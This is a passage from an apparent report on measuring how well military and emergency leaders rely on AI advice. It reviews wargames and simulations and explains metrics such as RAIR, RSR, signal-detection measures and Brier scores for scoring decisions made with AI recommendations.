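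Those three minutes are slightly less than the captain of the Vincennes had, and it would help to know how they were spent. If moving data between offices previously took most of the time, software could remove hours of delay and leave the approving officer as long as before to look at the target. If her own checks took up much of that time, the saving is less welcome. A commander who saves two hours could use ten minutes of them to ask questions, but she would look worse for it in an exercise that reports only the total time.

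CBS News reports no measure of whether the target was the right one. The planners presumably knew what was on the mock battlefield, so they could have scored the decision as well as timed it. One American soldier told CBS News that he would never be comfortable delegating a decision that was his to make as an officer. He was talking about systems that act without a person, so his comment is weak evidence of how he would treat a recommendation from Maven.

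### The Command and General Staff College wargame

The US Army Command and General Staff College ran a wargame with AI on 12 November 2025. Neither of the two public accounts is independent of the college. The instructors and students who ran the game wrote *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026) for Small Wars Journal. Hauck, a member of the college's public affairs office, wrote *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (2026), which adds interviews with the students who built the system.

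Thirty-two officers, in two groups of 16, spent three days planning a campaign in the Indo-Pacific to break through an enemy's defences and reopen access by sea. They then tested it in a wargame, where in each turn one side acts, the other reacts, and the first side responds. Officers normally work out the results with maps, tables and dice, which is slow. Here an AI agent did this on a software platform the Army already had, using the scenario, military doctrine and tables of how likely missiles were to hit. The agent acted mainly as an umpire, but it also recommended what information the commander should ask for.

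The students had two hours of instruction on using AI, writing prompts and overriding outputs. In each turn they entered their units' tasks and locations in a spreadsheet, and the agent returned 800 to 1,200 words on losses, fuel and enemy activity. The officers then met for 60 to 90 seconds to check the result, asked the agent to recalculate if necessary and moved on. Just reading that much text takes three to five minutes at 250 words a minute. The officers may have divided it up or read it before they met, but the pace left them little time to question it.

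The organisers report that the groups completed nine turns in total in under three hours, while teams working without AI completed two at most. They call this a fivefold increase. If nine is the sum for both groups, each completed four or five, only a little more than double the two turns of a team without AI. The organisers also argue that the nine turns were equivalent to 900 because each included hundreds of simulated repetitions. Repetition shows how widely a model's predictions vary, but it doesn't correct errors in the model, such as an underestimate of the enemy's missiles.

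They report that in the sixth turn the agent pointed out a base's fuel shortage that the supply planners had not noticed, a clear example of useful advice. They also write that the groups with AI identified 40% more risks and possible developments than the others, but they don't give the counts or say whether anyone checked that the additional risks were real. A language model can easily lengthen a list of risks, and a commander with limited time may be worse off with a longer one.

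When the agent underestimated the density of enemy missile salvos, the officers made the enemy more lethal. They used the missile tables to correct its estimates of losses when these were too optimistic, and they stopped it from moving supply units that nobody had ordered to move. Earlier versions of the game had shown an "unacceptable" bias towards the officers' own side, and the corrections suggest that some of that bias remained.

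This is the behaviour that an exercise in appropriate reliance should produce. The organisers describe the corrections as frequent but do not count them, and they have no record of the errors that nobody corrected. Some of this data would have been fairly easy to collect. The missile tables existed before the game began, so an instructor could have compared each loss estimate with them afterwards and noted whether the officers had caught the wrong ones, and whether any correction had made a good estimate worse.

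Opinions were again positive, and senior observers thought the final plans comparable to those of an experienced headquarters. Captain Regina Ebell, who helped build the agent, told Hauck that the most valuable lesson was not to accept the first answer. She had spent far longer with the agent than most of the 32 players, so she may have learned more than they did. The organisers want AI in every planning exercise at the college from the 2026–27 academic year, and want every mid-career officer to learn to check and override AI outputs quickly. Officers could practise this in the game, but the published results don't show how well they did it.

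The US Army War College, which teaches more senior officers, has also used AI to help run a wargame. Its staff revived a nineteenth-century Prussian format that relies more on an umpire's judgment than on fixed rules, and used AI to help write detailed responses to students' moves. War Room, the college's online journal, reports that the participating faculty considered the exercise a success. Students can play such a game well without having to accept or reject an AI recommendation, so a good result is evidence about their planning but not about their reliance on AI.

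### Crisis exercises

Role-playing games about AI crises give players practice in deciding what to do about AI. In Intelligence Rising, for example, players act as governments and technology companies competing to develop advanced AI. This is useful preparation for a minister or senior official. But players can make these decisions without advice from an AI system, so the game does not by itself prepare them to work with one, such as a flood model.

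In *Human-Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence*, Melih, Singh and colleagues (2025) recruited six people for a simulated chemical spill, with experience in fields such as emergency response, chemical engineering and logistics. Each team of three had an incident commander, a chemical specialist and a logistics officer. Each run simulated an hour in a crowded city, with spreading chemicals, moving crowds, emergency calls and social media posts. Five AI agents combined reports, predicted how the spill would spread, planned the use of resources, criticised plans and explained the results to the team.

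The researchers compared four arrangements. In the first, people worked with maps, spreadsheets and a chat room. In the second, AI agents worked alone after the commander gave them a goal. In the third, the agents wrote a complete plan, which the commander could only accept or reject. In the fourth, the researchers' own design, people and agents shared a live picture of the incident, agents explained their advice, and people could take over or reassign any task. The table gives averages over 20 runs of each arrangement.

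| Arrangement | People harmed | Minutes to contain a spill | Resources misallocated | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 185.4 | 55.2 | 8.1% | 68.3 |
| AI alone | 240.1 | 24.1 | 42.5% | None |
| Accept or reject | 112.9 | 41.8 | 19.3% | 81.2 |
| Researchers' design | 31.5 | 29.5 | 5.2% | 24.7 |

The AI agents working alone were the fastest and harmed the most people. An exercise that recorded only speed, as African Lion appears to have done, would have ranked them first. People working alone sent few resources to the wrong place but acted too slowly, so a score based only on the quality of each deployment would also have been misleading. Counting the people harmed accounts for both misdirected resources and slow action, and the public would hold a crisis manager responsible for that harm.

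The figures themselves deserve little weight. The teams in the 20 runs were drawn from the same six people, so they were not independent, and another six people might have done much better or worse. Melih and colleagues do not report the order in which the teams tried the arrangements, so practice may explain part of the difference. Their preprint still describes one of its figures as a placeholder.

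The accept-or-reject arrangement was also easy to outperform. If the commander rejected a plan, the agents had to start again. After a surprise explosion, one commander rejected a new 25-step plan because he didn't understand it, and the response stalled for eight minutes. He was right to ask for an explanation, but the rules gave him no way to get one without losing time. If an exercise is designed so that every objection loses the game, trainees will learn to stop objecting.

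The researchers planned to count how often people overrode task assignments in the researchers' own design, but they don't report the number. They would also have needed to count how many of those overrides were mistakes. The experiment compared ways of organising a team, so it can't show whether a course would have made the same people better at using any of them.

### What each exercise recorded

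"No figures" in this table means organisers collected or described something but published no numbers. A dash means the public accounts do not report it.

| Exercise | Speed | Plan quality | Workload | Opinion | Response to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second DASH, 2025 | AI under 10 seconds | AI about as accurate as people | No figures | Favourable | – |
| Third DASH, 2025 | People 19 minutes, AI under 1 | People 48% viable, best AI 97% | – | Trust rose | – |
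| MASH, May 2026 | One captain's estimate: five or six taskings in the time of one | Said to improve, no figures | – | Favourable | Operators reported faults, no figures |
| DASH, July 2026 | No figures | – | No figures | Favourable | – |
| African Lion 2026 | One officer's estimate: 3 minutes, down from 2 or 3 hours | – | – | Mixed | – |
| Staff college wargame, 2025 | Nine turns in total, against two at most per team without AI | 40% more risks identified | – | Favourable | Corrections described, no figures |
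| Chemical spill simulation, 2025 | Minutes to contain a spill | People harmed, resources misallocated | Questionnaire score | Trust score | Override count planned, no figures |

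## How to score a decision made with AI advice

To score a decision made with AI advice, an instructor needs four things: the leader's judgment before she sees the advice, the advice, her final decision, and a reference answer that the planners set before the exercise. In the flood example, the manager reads the gauge data and judges that the hospital can stay open. The model then recommends evacuating it, and she makes her final decision. Afterwards the instructor compares her first judgment, the model's recommendation and her final decision with the reference answer. None of the exercises in the last section has published records of all four.

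Researchers call this arrangement a judge-advisor system, with the person as judge and the AI as advisor. In Tsuchiya and Baba's *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), 348 online workers made predictions such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker read a profile, made a prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw an AI's prediction with a short explanation, and had to identify the features emphasized in the explanation to show that they had read it. Finally, they predicted again and rated their confidence again. An exercise for leaders could follow the same steps, with a staff briefing in place of the screen. It would need a similar attention check so that advice a leader missed isn't counted as advice they rejected.

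The cases also have to be hard enough that the manager's first judgment is sometimes wrong, or the model's advice can never correct her. The model has to be wrong sometimes too, so that she has errors to resist. Tsuchiya and Baba chose tasks that unaided people get right 60 to 70% of the time, and AI models that were right 70% of the time. Planners can seed errors in the model's advice, but to find cases that leaders sometimes get wrong, they would have to try them out beforehand on people who won't take the course.

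### Why record a first judgment?

Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a school will stay dry, and the manager leaves it open. She may have planned to leave it open anyway, or she may have been about to evacuate it until she saw the forecast. The advice misled her only in the second case. Course designers need to know which happened, because the first mistake calls for better teaching about floods and the second for better teaching about AI. They can tell only if the manager recorded her judgment before seeing the forecast.

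An instructor who can't record a leader's judgment before the leader sees the AI's advice could withhold the advice in some cases, chosen at random, and compare the results with and without it. This shows whether advice improves decisions on average, but not which decisions it changed.

Asking for a first judgment may change what people do. A leader who has committed herself in front of her staff may find it harder to back down, but having worked through the case, she may also be quicker to notice an error in the advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time if they were right and it was wrong. People tended to stick with their own answers, but this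 doesn't show that asking for those answers was the cause. One dataset came from an experiment on predicting rearrest that showed some participants the AI's prediction straight away, but Berger and colleagues used only the group that had answered first.

Instructors can check whether asking for a first judgment distorts their own course's results by asking for one in only a random half of the cases. It probably doesn't distort them much if the final decisions in both halves are about equally good and match the AI's advice about equally often.

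The record can be very short. Even the captain of the Vincennes would have needed only seconds to say "hostile" or "not hostile". The timing is harder to arrange for leaders who get AI output through their staff, because they need to see the underlying facts and commit to an answer before anyone briefs them on the recommendation.

### Five measures

With the four records, an instructor can calculate the following measures.

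| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Correct final decisions ÷ all decisions |
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the AI's advice ÷ all decisions |
| Override rate | Final decisions that differ from the AI's advice ÷ all decisions |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Changes to the right answer ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong |

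Agreement and override rates add up to 100%, so reporting both gives no more information than reporting one. Both are easy to collect because they don't require a reference answer, but without one they can't show whether anyone decided well.

RAIR and RSR need to be reported together, because a manager who always follows the model has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who never follows it has the reverse. A low RAIR suggests under-reliance on the model, and a low RSR suggests over-reliance.

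These formulas appear in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of research on the subject. The definitions in its main text are the ones to use, because the RSR formula in its appendix has the same numerator and denominator and would give every trainee a perfect score.

### One leader and 100 decisions

Suppose the manager makes 100 yes-or-no decisions in an exercise, such as whether to evacuate a building. Her first judgments and the model's advice compare with the reference answers as follows.

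| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manager first right | 58 | 12 |
| Manager first wrong | 22 | 8 |

On her own she would get 70 right, and the model would get 80. If she keeps her answer whenever the model agrees with it, only the 34 disagreements can change her score. The model could correct her in 22 of them and mislead her in 12. These numbers are invented, but they are close to those in the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, where the AI was right and the person wrong in 21% of cases, and the reverse was true in 13%.

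Before any training, the manager accepts 18 of the 22 good corrections and resists 4 of the 12 bad ones, so she gets 58 + 18 + 4 = 80 decisions right. A course in general scepticism might lead her to accept 12 good corrections and resist 10 bad ones, which again gives 80 right. A course in discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, might lead her to accept 18 good corrections and resist 9 bad ones, which gives 85 right.

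| Measure | Before training | After scepticism course | After discrimination course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| Agreement rate | 92% | 80% | 87% |
| Override rate | 8% | 20% | 13% |
| RAIR | 82% (18 of 22) | 55% (12 of 22) | 82% (18 of 22) |
| RSR | 33% (4 of 12) | 83% (10 of 12) | 75% (9 of 12) |

The scepticism course changes her behaviour a great deal but leaves her final accuracy the same, because she resists six more errors and misses six more corrections. Both before training and after the scepticism course, she does no better than if she had followed the AI every time. Results should therefore include what the person and the AI would each have scored alone.

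The override rate is the most misleading of the five measures here. Half of her overrides are right both before training (4 of 8) and after the scepticism course (10 of 20), while 9 of 13 are right after the discrimination course. Someone who took overriding as evidence of independent thinking would still rank the scepticism course first.

RAIR and RSR show how the courses differ. Both courses raised RSR, but the scepticism course also lowered RAIR, while the discrimination course left it unchanged. The percentages are rough because there were so few cases, and a single decision changes RSR by eight percentage points.

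Changes in these two rates can come from better discrimination or from a greater readiness to accept or reject advice in general. Berger and colleagues separate the two with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise. Its measure of discrimination is d′ ("d-prime"), and its measure of general leaning is c. In terms of RAIR and RSR,

d′ = z(RAIR) − z(1 − RSR)

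c = −½ × [z(RAIR) + z(1 − RSR)]

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A negative c means that the person leans towards accepting advice, and a positive c means that she leans towards rejecting it.

Before training, the manager has a d′ of 0.48 and a c of −0.67. After the scepticism course they are 1.08 and 0.43, and after the discrimination course 1.58 and −0.12. The scepticism course improved her discrimination somewhat, but she lost the benefit by rejecting too much advice. A course that made her warier without improving her discrimination would have done harm. To resist 10 of the 12 errors with a d′ of 0.48, she would have had to accept only about 7 of the 22 good corrections, leaving her with 75 right. Her d′ before training is close to that of people in the ten datasets, where the rates of 34% and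 80% imply a d′ of about 0.43.

An experiment on used-car prices shows why the distinction matters. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people advice from an AI that used both photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw what the AI had concluded from each source. When the two conclusions matched, people who could see them followed the advice more. But the researchers had arranged the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its sources agreed. Participants relied on it more without getting better at spotting its errors. Mishra and colleagues point out that a team's accuracy can rise because people rely on the AI more or because they get better at telling when it is wrong, so accuracy alone can't show whether they have learned to tell the difference.

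The mix of cases also affects final accuracy. The manager's scores before training and after the scepticism course are equal only because there were 22 chances to be corrected and 12 to be misled. Suppose a better model gave her 30 chances to be corrected and 4 to be misled, and she accepted and resisted advice at the same rates. She would get about 26 of those 34 disagreements right without training, but only about 20 after the scepticism course. An exercise with many seeded errors will therefore make a sceptical leader look better than she would with a more accurate system. If an instructor reports RAIR and RSR, others can estimate roughly how she would do with such a system, though she might behave differently once she knew how accurate it was.

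### When one kind of error costs more

Final accuracy counts every wrong decision equally, but in many jobs accepting a bad recommendation does more harm than missing a good one. Suppose each accepted error adds five penalty points and each missed correction adds one. Before training, the manager accepts 8 errors and misses 4 corrections, for a total of 44 points (8 × 5 + 4). After the scepticism course she accepts 2 errors and misses 10 corrections, for a total of 20. After the discrimination course she accepts 3 and misses 4, for a total of 19. These totals omit the eight cases in which she and the model were both wrong, because those cases would add the same amount to each.

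The scepticism course, which seemed useless when scored by final accuracy, now looks almost as good as the discrimination course. If an accepted error were more than six times as bad as a missed correction, the scepticism course would be better. This is a reasonable argument for teaching general caution where a wrong strike or a needless shutdown would be disastrous.

Planners also have a reason to fix the weights before they see any results, since a small change afterwards could reverse the ranking of two courses. The right weight is often hard to judge. A Patriot crew may kill friendly airmen by accepting a false alarm, or let a missile through by rejecting a true one. In the flood example, the harm depends mostly on which way the manager errs, because leaving people in a house that floods is worse than moving them unnecessarily, whoever made the first suggestion. Planners who can estimate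 such consequences should probably weight them directly.

### How researchers have measured reliance

Raees and Papangelis searched two research databases for experiments published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance from people's behavior. They found 22 and grouped them under three views of what makes reliance appropriate.

Ten studies take the "traditional view", which compares the final decision with the advice and ignores what the person thought at first. In the 100-decision example, the model is wrong 20 times. Before training, the manager's final decision gives the same wrong answer in 16 of those cases, so her over-reliance is 80%. But in eight of the 16, she had already made the same mistake on her own.

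Another ten studies take the appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 along with RAIR and RSR. This view excludes cases where the person and the AI agreed at first, because those cases can't show whether the person told good advice from bad. In the 12 remaining cases where the untrained manager was right at first, she followed the AI's wrong advice in 8, or 67%. The review's appendix defines over-reliance as those 8 cases divided by all 34 disagreements, or 24%. A course could therefore report over-reliance of 80%, 67% or 24% from the same decisions, so readers need to know the denominator to interpret the figure.

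The remaining two studies take the dominance view, in which the test is whether the technology's influence on people does good or harm. Before training, the model's advice improves 18 of the manager's decisions and spoils 8, a net gain of 10. After the scepticism course it improves 12 and spoils 2, again a net gain of 10, and after the discrimination course it improves 18 and spoils 3, a net gain of 15. Researchers who take this view use a potentially confusing term, "beneficial over-reliance", for when a person drops a wrong answer for the AI's right one, which isn't over-reliance in ordinary usage.

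The appropriateness view seems the most useful for training leaders, because it isolates the decisions in which the leader had to choose between her own judgment and the AI's. But a leader who shares the AI's mistakes will go wrong in many cases that RAIR and RSR leave out, so evaluators should also report final accuracy.

The studies are more useful for choosing measures than for deciding what counts as a good score. Twenty of the 22 used novices, mostly online workers, on tasks that included classifying birds, judging hotel reviews and finding a way through mazes. Seven used a simulated AI. The formulas work just as well for a general as for an online worker, but these experiments can't show whether a general with an RSR of 75% is good or bad at her job. Researchers measured over-reliance in 13 studies and under-reliance in 8.

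Many of the studies also asked people how much they trusted the AI. Trust is an attitude, and Raees and Papangelis give reasons why it may not match reliance, which is behaviour. Someone may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with her, right or wrong, or use a system she distrusts because she has no alternative. In the 100-decision example, the manager might rate her trust lower after either course, and the ratings wouldn't show which course had left her unable to recognise good advice.

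A questionnaire can still help to explain a result. A leader with a low RAIR may have distrusted the model, misunderstood it or simply been sure of herself. But there are many competing scales for trust, and the National Academies report concluded that their reliability and validity still had to be established.

### Decisions with no single right answer

An evacuation plan for a district is harder to score than a prediction of whether a building will flood, because a plan can be good in many different ways. One solution is to have experts score the possible decisions in advance.

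A study of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how to score decisions carefully. For *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) wrote six difficult cases based on real patients. In each, a physician had to choose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Before recruiting participants, the researchers asked five experienced intensive-care physicians to score every option from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). The experts didn't see the AI's advice, so it couldn't influence their scores. If their scores for an option differed by more than three points, they discussed it until they agreed. Otherwise the researchers used the median.

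The experts had to discuss 28 of the 88 options, which shows how much good physicians can disagree about a hard case. In each case, one to four options received the top score, and the researchers counted any of these as optimal. In some cases even the best option scored only 5. The researchers repeated the analysis with a looser standard that also counted options scoring 6 or more, and got much the same result. This check is worth copying, because a course shouldn't look effective only at one cut-off.

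The researchers then tested 228 American critical-care physicians. The advice took one of three forms: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. The AI was poor at these cases, and always following its recommended treatment would have led to an optimal choice 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose optimally 56.3% of the time, far more often than if they had always followed it. Physicians without advice chose optimally 47.1% of the time, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that the advice helped.

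Part of the explanation may be that the physicians adapted the advice. The options formed a grid, with fluids on one axis and drugs on the other, so the researchers could see when someone chose a plan one step away from the recommendation, such as by accepting the advice on fluids but adding a drug. When the recommendation was poor, these neighbouring plans were optimal far more often than plans further away. A measure that allows only "followed" and "rejected" would count all the neighbouring plans as rejections. The same problem would arise with a manager who agrees to evacuate the hospital but does it at noon instead of midnight.

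This finding should be treated with some caution because the researchers added the analysis after collecting the data, and neighbouring plans may have scored well only because the best treatment happened to lie next to the AI's. The researchers also didn't record a first judgment. Each physician saw one randomly chosen case without advice, and the researchers compared those cases with the rest. This let them estimate how advice shifted choices across the group, but not calculate RAIR or RSR. They can't tell whether a particular physician moved towards the AI's plan or had favoured the neighbouring one from the start.

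An exercise for commanders could use the same method. Experienced officers would score a list of possible plans before the exercise, without knowing what the AI would recommend. If the trainees write their own plans, the officers have to score them afterwards, and they shouldn't know who wrote each plan or whether AI was involved. Expert scores are still a substitute for the outcome. Officers with similar training may share a mistaken assumption and give lower marks to a trainee who doesn't make it.

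Output from a language model is harder to score because a long plan can be mostly right but still contain errors. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have done little to develop measures for it. An instructor can divide the plan into claims that someone can check, such as whether a bridge will carry a truck or the fuel will last until Tuesday. The instructor can then ask the trainee to answer each question before seeing the plan, show the plan, and calculate RAIR and RSR across the claims.

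### Scoring forecasts

Some judgments can't be scored right away because they are about the future. For example, a minister may have to judge whether a neighbouring government will fall within six months. She can estimate the probability, look at the AI's estimate, and then give a revised one. Her staff can score both of her estimates when the six months are over.

A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the minister first puts the chance that the government falls at 60%, then raises it to 80% after seeing the AI's forecast of 90%. Her score improves from 0.16 to 0.04 if the government falls, but worsens from 0.36 to 0.64 if it survives. One forecast shows very little, so the staff need to average the scores over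 many.

The minister moved 20 points of the 30 between her first forecast and the AI's, which gives a "weight of advice" of two-thirds. Researchers calculate this by dividing the change in a person's estimate by the gap between her first estimate and the advice. Like the agreement rate, it measures how far she followed the AI, and says nothing about whether she was right to. (The review's appendix prints this formula upside down.)

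Staff can also check whether forecasts are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. This check is useful but not enough, because calibrated forecasts can still be no help in making a decision. In the flood model's district, 60 of 200 buildings flooded, so a forecaster who gave every building a 30% chance would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing which ones to evacuate. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the weakest form of calibration. Stronger forms require forecasts to be calibrated within smaller groups of similar cases. The paper also notes that people are typically poor at stating calibrated confidence, so leaders may need practice at giving probabilities before their forecasts show much about their use of AI.

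Unlike a forecast, a decision usually shouldn't be scored against what happened. If the manager evacuates a hospital that had a 60% chance of flooding and it stays dry, her decision wasn't wrong. The experts in the sepsis study scored each treatment on the information available at the time, which is fairer and depends less on luck.

### Scoring a team

Leaders rarely decide alone, so a score for the final decision may credit or blame the wrong person. Suppose an analyst warns that a gauge is broken, a deputy cuts the warning from the briefing, and the manager accepts the model's forecast. Her RSR falls, although the briefing gave her no reason to doubt the forecast. If all three had recorded a judgment before and after seeing the model's output or the briefing, the instructor could find where the team lost the right answer.

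The National Academies committee listed further measures for teams of people and AI. The basic ones are the quality of the outcome and the time taken. Others cover the team's communication and coordination, its members' workload, and their situation awareness (how well they know what is going on around them). Researchers have studied measures of workload and situation awareness for many years, and the committee considered them well validated.

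Researchers increasingly measure teamwork from communication data, because most teams already produce it and nobody has to stop work to fill in a form. They look mainly at who talks to whom and when, and less at what people say. For a leader, the content matters at least as much, because frequent messages are little use if they leave out the information the decision depends on. In an experiment the committee cites, an AI team member volunteered less information than people did, and over time the people volunteered less too.

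The committee also describes ways to test people's mental models of an AI system, or how they think it works. One is to ask them to predict what it will do. Before the forecast appears, an instructor could ask the manager whether the model is likely to forecast a narrow valley accurately, then check her answer. This would help show whether she has learned where the model fails, which a trust rating wouldn't reveal. The committee thought that these tests, too, needed more validation.

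Teams also have to cope when the AI meets a situation it can't handle. The usual measure is recovery time, the time from the system's failure until people have successfully taken over. An instructor could have the flood model stop updating halfway through an exercise and time how long the team takes to notice and return to the raw gauge readings. The committee also wanted broader measures of resilience, but found that work on them was still at an early stage.

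Finally, a team can use first judgments to compare itself with a simple rule. Berger and colleagues tested one in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, this rule was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, although it needed the second person in 22 to 49% of cases. If several trainees record first judgments on the same cases, an instructor can use them to calculate how accurate the rule would have been, without running another exercise.

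The comparison should use the same weights as the rest of the scoring. The tie-breakers backed the AI more often when it was right, but they rejected only 47% of its errors, compared with 80% for people who had received advice. If accepting an error is weighted five times as heavily as missing a correction, the penalty is about 41 points per 100 cases for the tie-breaker rule and 27 for people with advice. The rule would therefore be the worse choice, even though it is more accurate.

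## Why results are rarely measured in a standard way

Organisers seldom publish the records needed to score a decision, although most are quick to collect. Effort is therefore at most part of the reason. Other causes are what the exercises are for, how people play them, the software, who owns the data and what schools have to report.

### Exercises with another purpose

The people who pay for an exercise usually have goals other than measuring the trainees. A unit about to deploy wants to rehearse, and a company wants to show its product. The Air Force ran its DASH sprints to develop software with the people who use it.

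Sponsors may also have a stake in the result. In GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), both defence officials and contractors said that analytic wargames, which armed forces run to study a problem rather than to teach the players, are open to bias, such as a design that makes one result likely. One military command wondered whether an aerospace contractor was using a game to recommend systems it sold. Games run inside the defence department can have the same problem if an unflattering result would embarrass the sponsor. An article in War on the Rocks raises the question of whether the services' wargames invariably "validate" the services' own concepts. Similarly, when a sponsor demonstrates a new tool, an officer who rejects its advice is unwelcome even if the officer is right.

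Organisers could set aside ten decisions for scoring without giving up their main purpose. Someone outside the sponsor's chain of command should score them. Officials at the Naval War College and the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory told GAO that this kind of separation helps their staff resist pressure from sponsors.

Companies sometimes publish unwelcome results. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a planning assistant that CAE, a simulation company, had built on OpenAI's language models. Most of the researchers worked for CAE. Ten people guarded a simulated site in four runs, with and without the assistant, against either five or fourteen threats. The researchers varied the order of the runs so that practice wouldn't favour one condition. The assistant's suggestions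 were credible, but people didn't handle the threats measurably better or faster with them, and the assistant distracted people, especially when they were busy.

With ten participants, all CAE employees without military experience, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. But the threats appeared at set times, so another team could repeat the test with commanders. To measure reliance as well as performance, that team would need to record participants' judgments before they saw the AI's advice and put deliberate errors in that advice.

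### Free choices, small groups and luck

A wargame is hard to score because players can do so many things. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) argues that designers have to trade off realism, engagement and analytical usefulness. A simple game with few decisions produces clean data, but players may get bored and choose carelessly. The more options players have, the more players researchers need for a statistically significant result. If 16 officers play a game once and can move any unit anywhere, their instructor will have very little to compare with next year's class.

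Luck adds to the problem. Reddie and colleagues describe Island Intercept, a Taiwan crisis game in which an umpire rolls dice to decide what happens. That may be realistic, but a team can accept terrible advice and still win. An instructor should therefore score the decision before the umpire rolls the dice.

Some researchers have made games comparable by limiting the players' freedom. The International Crisis War Game, which tests how cyberattacks on nuclear command systems affect the risk of nuclear war, has a scripted adversary. Nothing the players do in the first round changes the second, so every team faces the same crisis. But players may care less about decisions that have no consequences.

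The game in *Human vs. Machine* (2024) is closer to a leader's work with AI. Players advised the US president in a crisis with China, chose actions from a fixed list and wrote rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon. Researchers randomly assigned each team a weapon whose AI had high or low accuracy, and a crew with high or low training. If teams with the less accurate weapon wrote stricter rules, and there were enough teams to rule out chance, the difference must have come from what they knew about the weapon. This design tests whether leaders can set sensible limits on AI, which few courses do.

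A staff college could leave most of its wargame unscripted but include the same four decisions in every run, each with AI advice that the planners know to be right or wrong. It could then compare those decisions from year to year, even if the rest of the game varied.

The groups tested are also small. Suppose a course raises the chance that a leader catches a certain wrong recommendation from 50% to 75%. If an instructor tests four trained leaders and four untrained ones, the trained group will do no better about a third of the time, just by luck. If ten instructors each run this test and pool their results, the chance of that falls to about one in a hundred. But they can pool their results only if they all recorded the same thing, on cases of about the same difficulty.

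Trials of human-AI teams are also hard to compare over time because participants differ in skill, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which is about AI research rather than command. The paper recommends stating participants' skill level clearly, which an exercise organiser could easily do.

After a course, participants move on to different jobs. Marine Corps Times (2024) reported on a study commissioned by Congress, in which the services and their schools repeatedly said that graduates' next posts often don't build on what they learned. An officer who has learned to question a targeting model may spend two years in a job without one, and then, however good the course was, her school would have no behaviour to measure.

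### Software that changes between courses

A spring class and an autumn class may train on different systems with the same name. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which examined 13 purchases by four US agencies, found that agencies often buy AI as a continuing service. Vendors can upgrade it quickly, and a model can become less reliable over time, which engineers call model drift. An instructor comparing the two classes would then have the same problem as in the MASH sprint, where the software changed while the crews were practising.

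No ready-made test can correct for this. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests don't exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex. An agency can still test its own software repeatedly. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, runs a set of tests on leading models over time, partly to see whether new versions justify their higher prices.

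A school could do the same on a small scale by giving the current version of its software a fixed set of cases before each course. It could also save one version's advice and use it in every final exam, so that each class would face the same right and wrong recommendations. Over time, the saved advice would prepare students for mistakes that newer software no longer makes, so the school would also need some cases with the current version.

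Some agencies have bought software without securing the right to have it tested. Officials at FEMA, the US disaster agency, needed a tool for natural hazard planning and used an existing contract to meet their deadlines. They told GAO that the contract didn't let them require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

### Secret games and vendors' data

Organisers usually hold US military wargames in secure facilities because the games are classified. Outsiders can't compare the results, and even people with security clearances struggle to. The Pentagon has had a wargaming repository since 2015, when it began an initiative to revive wargaming, but most organisers don't have to add to it. Officials told GAO that the repository "lacks consistent wargame reporting standards" and is hard to navigate. Several officials didn't know it existed. The Army and the National Reconnaissance Office,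 which runs US spy satellites, keep wargame data in their own systems, and the Navy was building one too. The War on the Rocks article adds that basic information about a game's design, scenario and lessons is often missing.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A scenario may reveal a war plan. Even a statistic could help an enemy. If a report showed that commanders accept 60% of wrong recommendations, an enemy would have more reason to feed false data to their software. But a school can test reliance on AI with an invented, unclassified case, such as the flood. For classified games, organisers could give the counts to an evaluator with the right clearance and leave out the scenario.

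Vendors can also control data that an evaluator needs. FEMA has a system that assesses disaster damage from geospatial data, but officials told GAO they couldn't share its output with other federal and state partners because they hadn't obtained certain data rights when they awarded the contract. The same restriction could make it impossible to score a state manager's decisions in a joint exercise, because evaluators need a record of the model output she saw.

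The officials who manage Maven said the Defense Department made a related mistake when it first funded the system without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities quickly. They then found that they couldn't hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables, and are now adding performance metrics before they award follow-on contracts.

An agency that plans to train people on a system should ask, before signing the contract, for a log of every recommendation, with the time and software version, and for the right to share that log with trainers and evaluators. Agencies may keep learning this separately. GAO found that none of the four agencies it studied was systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases, though all four agreed to start.

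### What schools and units have to report

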